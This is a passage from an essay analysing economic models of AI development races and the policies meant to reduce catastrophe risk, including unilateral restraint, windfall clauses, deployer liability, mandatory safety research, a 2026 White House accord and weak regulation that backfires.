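Because the looser state determines the risk, South's restraint lowers it only if North also becomes less loose. If South commits to a looseness of 1, North's best response drops from 1.35 to 1.28, since North needs less looseness to stay ahead. The risk falls from 9.1 to 8.2 percent, about a fifth of the reduction that a cap of 1 on both states would bring. South's payoff falls from 1.136 to 1.091, and North's rises to 1.203.

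If both states are at 2, South can achieve much more by binding itself to 1.35, because this gives North a reason to come down to 1.35 as well. The risk then falls from 20 to 9.1 percent, and both are better off. However, North has to believe that South cannot change its mind, and a third state that stayed at 2 would spoil the effect.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm in their model convincingly commits to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm under less pressure to move fast can spend more of its resources on safety.

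Gan's three laboratories respond less. Starting from the baseline of a 50 percent research share and a 75 percent risk, he holds one laboratory at a lower share and lets the other two adjust:

| Share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' share | Risk | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one laboratory limits itself alone, the risk falls by 27 to 30 percent of the amount it would fall if the same limit bound all three. Most of this reduction comes from the danger that the laboratory itself no longer creates. According to a calculation from Gan's figures, the most extreme restraint by one laboratory would cut the risk to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not respond, and their slowing down would lower it by only another four percentage points.

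The rivals slow down because, with one competitor almost out of the race, each has nearly an even chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe. A smaller slowdown may not have this effect. Gan shows that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize, divided by a laboratory's value without it, is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. This threshold is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four. His baseline prize is exactly 3, so when one of three laboratories first slows down slightly, the other two don't respond.

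### Fewer firms, fewer chips or a public laboratory

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider consolidation, limits on resources and a cautious public developer, and find that each can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda wants the government to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

The order matters because a limit on computing power that lowers the risk in a crowded market would raise it if mergers shrank the market below the critical size. The government would then do better to lift the limit.

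Polborn's earlier model provides less support for consolidation. In that model, two competitors are usually worse than three when prizes are small, and only a merger into a single developer removes the danger.

According to an article from UChicago Harris, a public project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, according to the same article. In this model, another ordinary competitor would make the race riskier, so the benefit depends on the public project staying cautious under pressure. Even a cautious project would make little difference in the weakest-link race. If a public developer joined North and South and stayed at a looseness of 1, their lowest equilibrium risk would still be about 9.1 percent.

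### Sharing the prize

How much a tax on the winner lowers the risk depends on where the money goes. In the worked example, a tax that destroys half the prize lowers the risk to 26.8 percent. Making the winner give a quarter of the prize to the loser also halves the gap between winning and losing, but leaves the average value of surviving unchanged. The risk then falls slightly further, to 26.3 percent.

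This small advantage becomes large when the prize is large. With π = 9, destroying half the prize lowers A by only 15 percent, while giving a quarter of it to the loser still cuts A in half. Softening the loss is therefore a much more effective way to restrain a state that fears defeat than reducing the winner's gain.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *windfall clause*, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add it to the winner-only race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Let w be the share of the prize that the winner pledges, and d the fraction of its value that the firms feel they lose when it goes to good causes instead of the winner. The pledge multiplies enmity by

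(1 − w) / (1 − wd).

In the earlier race, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 0.5. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The example assumes that the teams value donations at 80 percent of what the winner would get from keeping the money, so d is 0.2. These values are not from the paper. If the winner must donate half the prize, the leader raises its safety to 0.36. If it must donate 83 percent, enmity falls to 0.1, the leader's safety reaches 1 and the risk disappears.

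The larger pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.83 and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.75, because a small share of a prize that arrives safely is worth more than all of a prize that probably never arrives. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

Each firm would still prefer that only the others signed the pledge. To address this, Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. A more serious difficulty is that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money, and the pledge does not reduce enmity if nobody expects the winner to honour it.

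### Making the deployer pay

In the deployment race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared cost of a catastrophe, C, cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, but a liability L that falls only on the deployer does not. Going first is then better than going second only if the value of a safe system, V, exceeds

[I + (1 − q)L] / q,

where q is the chance that the system is safe and I is the cost of deploying it. With q = 0.8, C = 200 and I = 10, the threshold is 12.5 without liability, 62.5 if L equals C and 112.5 if L equals 2C. At 62.5, safe success would make up for the deployer's own expected losses, leaving the liability aside. At 112.5, it would make up for the rival's as well. Tan therefore proposes a liability of 2C.

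Sharing the prize could produce the same threshold. The loser's share would have to be

(1 − q)C / [I + 2(1 − q)C],

which is 44 percent in the example and approaches one half as C grows.

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so Tan proposes that the deployer hand over the money beforehand, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. The deployer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. His rule suits severe disasters that people survive, and he argues that smaller sums would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

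The reply is better than Tan's figure suggests. In the example, a deployer pays the original liability only if its system fails, which happens 20 percent of the time, but it would forfeit the deposit every time it deployed without a certificate. A deposit of 80 would therefore raise the threshold as far as a liability of 400. Safety would then depend on the certifier, since a developer with a certificate gets its deposit back and faces the same temptation as before.

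Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that liability and windfall clauses both need an enforcer with power over every player, and no world government exists. He proposes a voluntary intermediary that would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them a fee and spend it on alignment research. But this cooperation also speeds up the race. By Kapelko's own analysis, the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable, and arranging more deals would not fix that.

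Liability can also make a race unstable if only the most reckless player has to pay. In Polborn's model, two players at the same dangerous level of risk would each want to take slightly less risk than the other, to escape liability while barely reducing their odds of winning. If one did, the other would want to do the same. No pair of fixed risk levels would then be an equilibrium, so it is hard to say how much safer the race would be.

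### Publishing discoveries and requiring safety research

Gan tests a more complete version of shared discoveries, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them work from the same frontier. When one laboratory does more research, it brings forward every laboratory's arrival. It therefore gains no advantage in the contest, and it bears the full effect of its research on the shared hazard. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the laboratories slow to the pace a common rule would set.

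| Policy for the three laboratories | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 10% of computing power for safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Immediate publication | 0.06% on average | 6% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

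Publication does better than removing the contest alone, which would still leave each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard from its own research. But this result holds only if every finding reaches every laboratory immediately. Delays and secret research each restore part of the contest. Gan's calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. If publication brought new competitors into the race, the benefit could easily disappear.

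Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but the laboratories partly offset the reduction by racing faster. When the required safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. Interpolation from Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept their research share at 50 percent. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

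The 75 percent figure also shows a weakness in the model. With another 25 percent going to safety, these laboratories have no computing power left for customers, which no real company would accept. The need for revenue would probably keep them below 75 percent, and the safety requirement would then work better than Gan calculates.

When safety research becomes more productive, laboratories race faster and offset a similar share of the benefit. If productivity rose by half, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent if the research share stayed the same, but faster racing would raise it to 59 percent. If productivity doubled, the risk would be 32 percent without faster racing and 44 percent with it. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

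### The White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. According to its text, turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

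The monitoring covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. In his model, each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord. The audits can lower risk only by increasing or improving safety work, and faster racing then cancels part of the benefit. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not slow the race either, because each company would still choose its own speed.

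This is a fair account of the incentives, but Gan's model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous system and persuades a company not to use it. It also leaves out what auditors might contribute to a later agreement on speed, which would need someone to check that the companies complied.

An agreement on speed would also raise questions of competition law, since rivals who agree to slow their research might be suspected of agreeing on prices too. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying joint work on standards case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. He sees a case for treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though his model does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

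### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a supply chain instead of a race. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level. A developer then builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how safe to make it. Finally, a specialist adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own safety work, and its cost grows with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

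In the simplest example, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 of that level. Suppose a regulator then requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will meet the requirement on its own and still make a small profit. The final level falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

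By the same formulas, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The reduction in safety is small at 0.49 and grows to a quarter just above 0.375. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist makes the product less safe.

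Regulating both firms avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without regulation, both firms would like to promise this much, but the specialist would break its promise once the developer had done its part.

The developer in this model can neglect safety because the specialist can make up for it. In the weakest-link race, nobody can make up for a reckless rival, so limiting one player does not free the other to neglect safety. When South alone is bound to a looseness of 1, North becomes slightly more careful.
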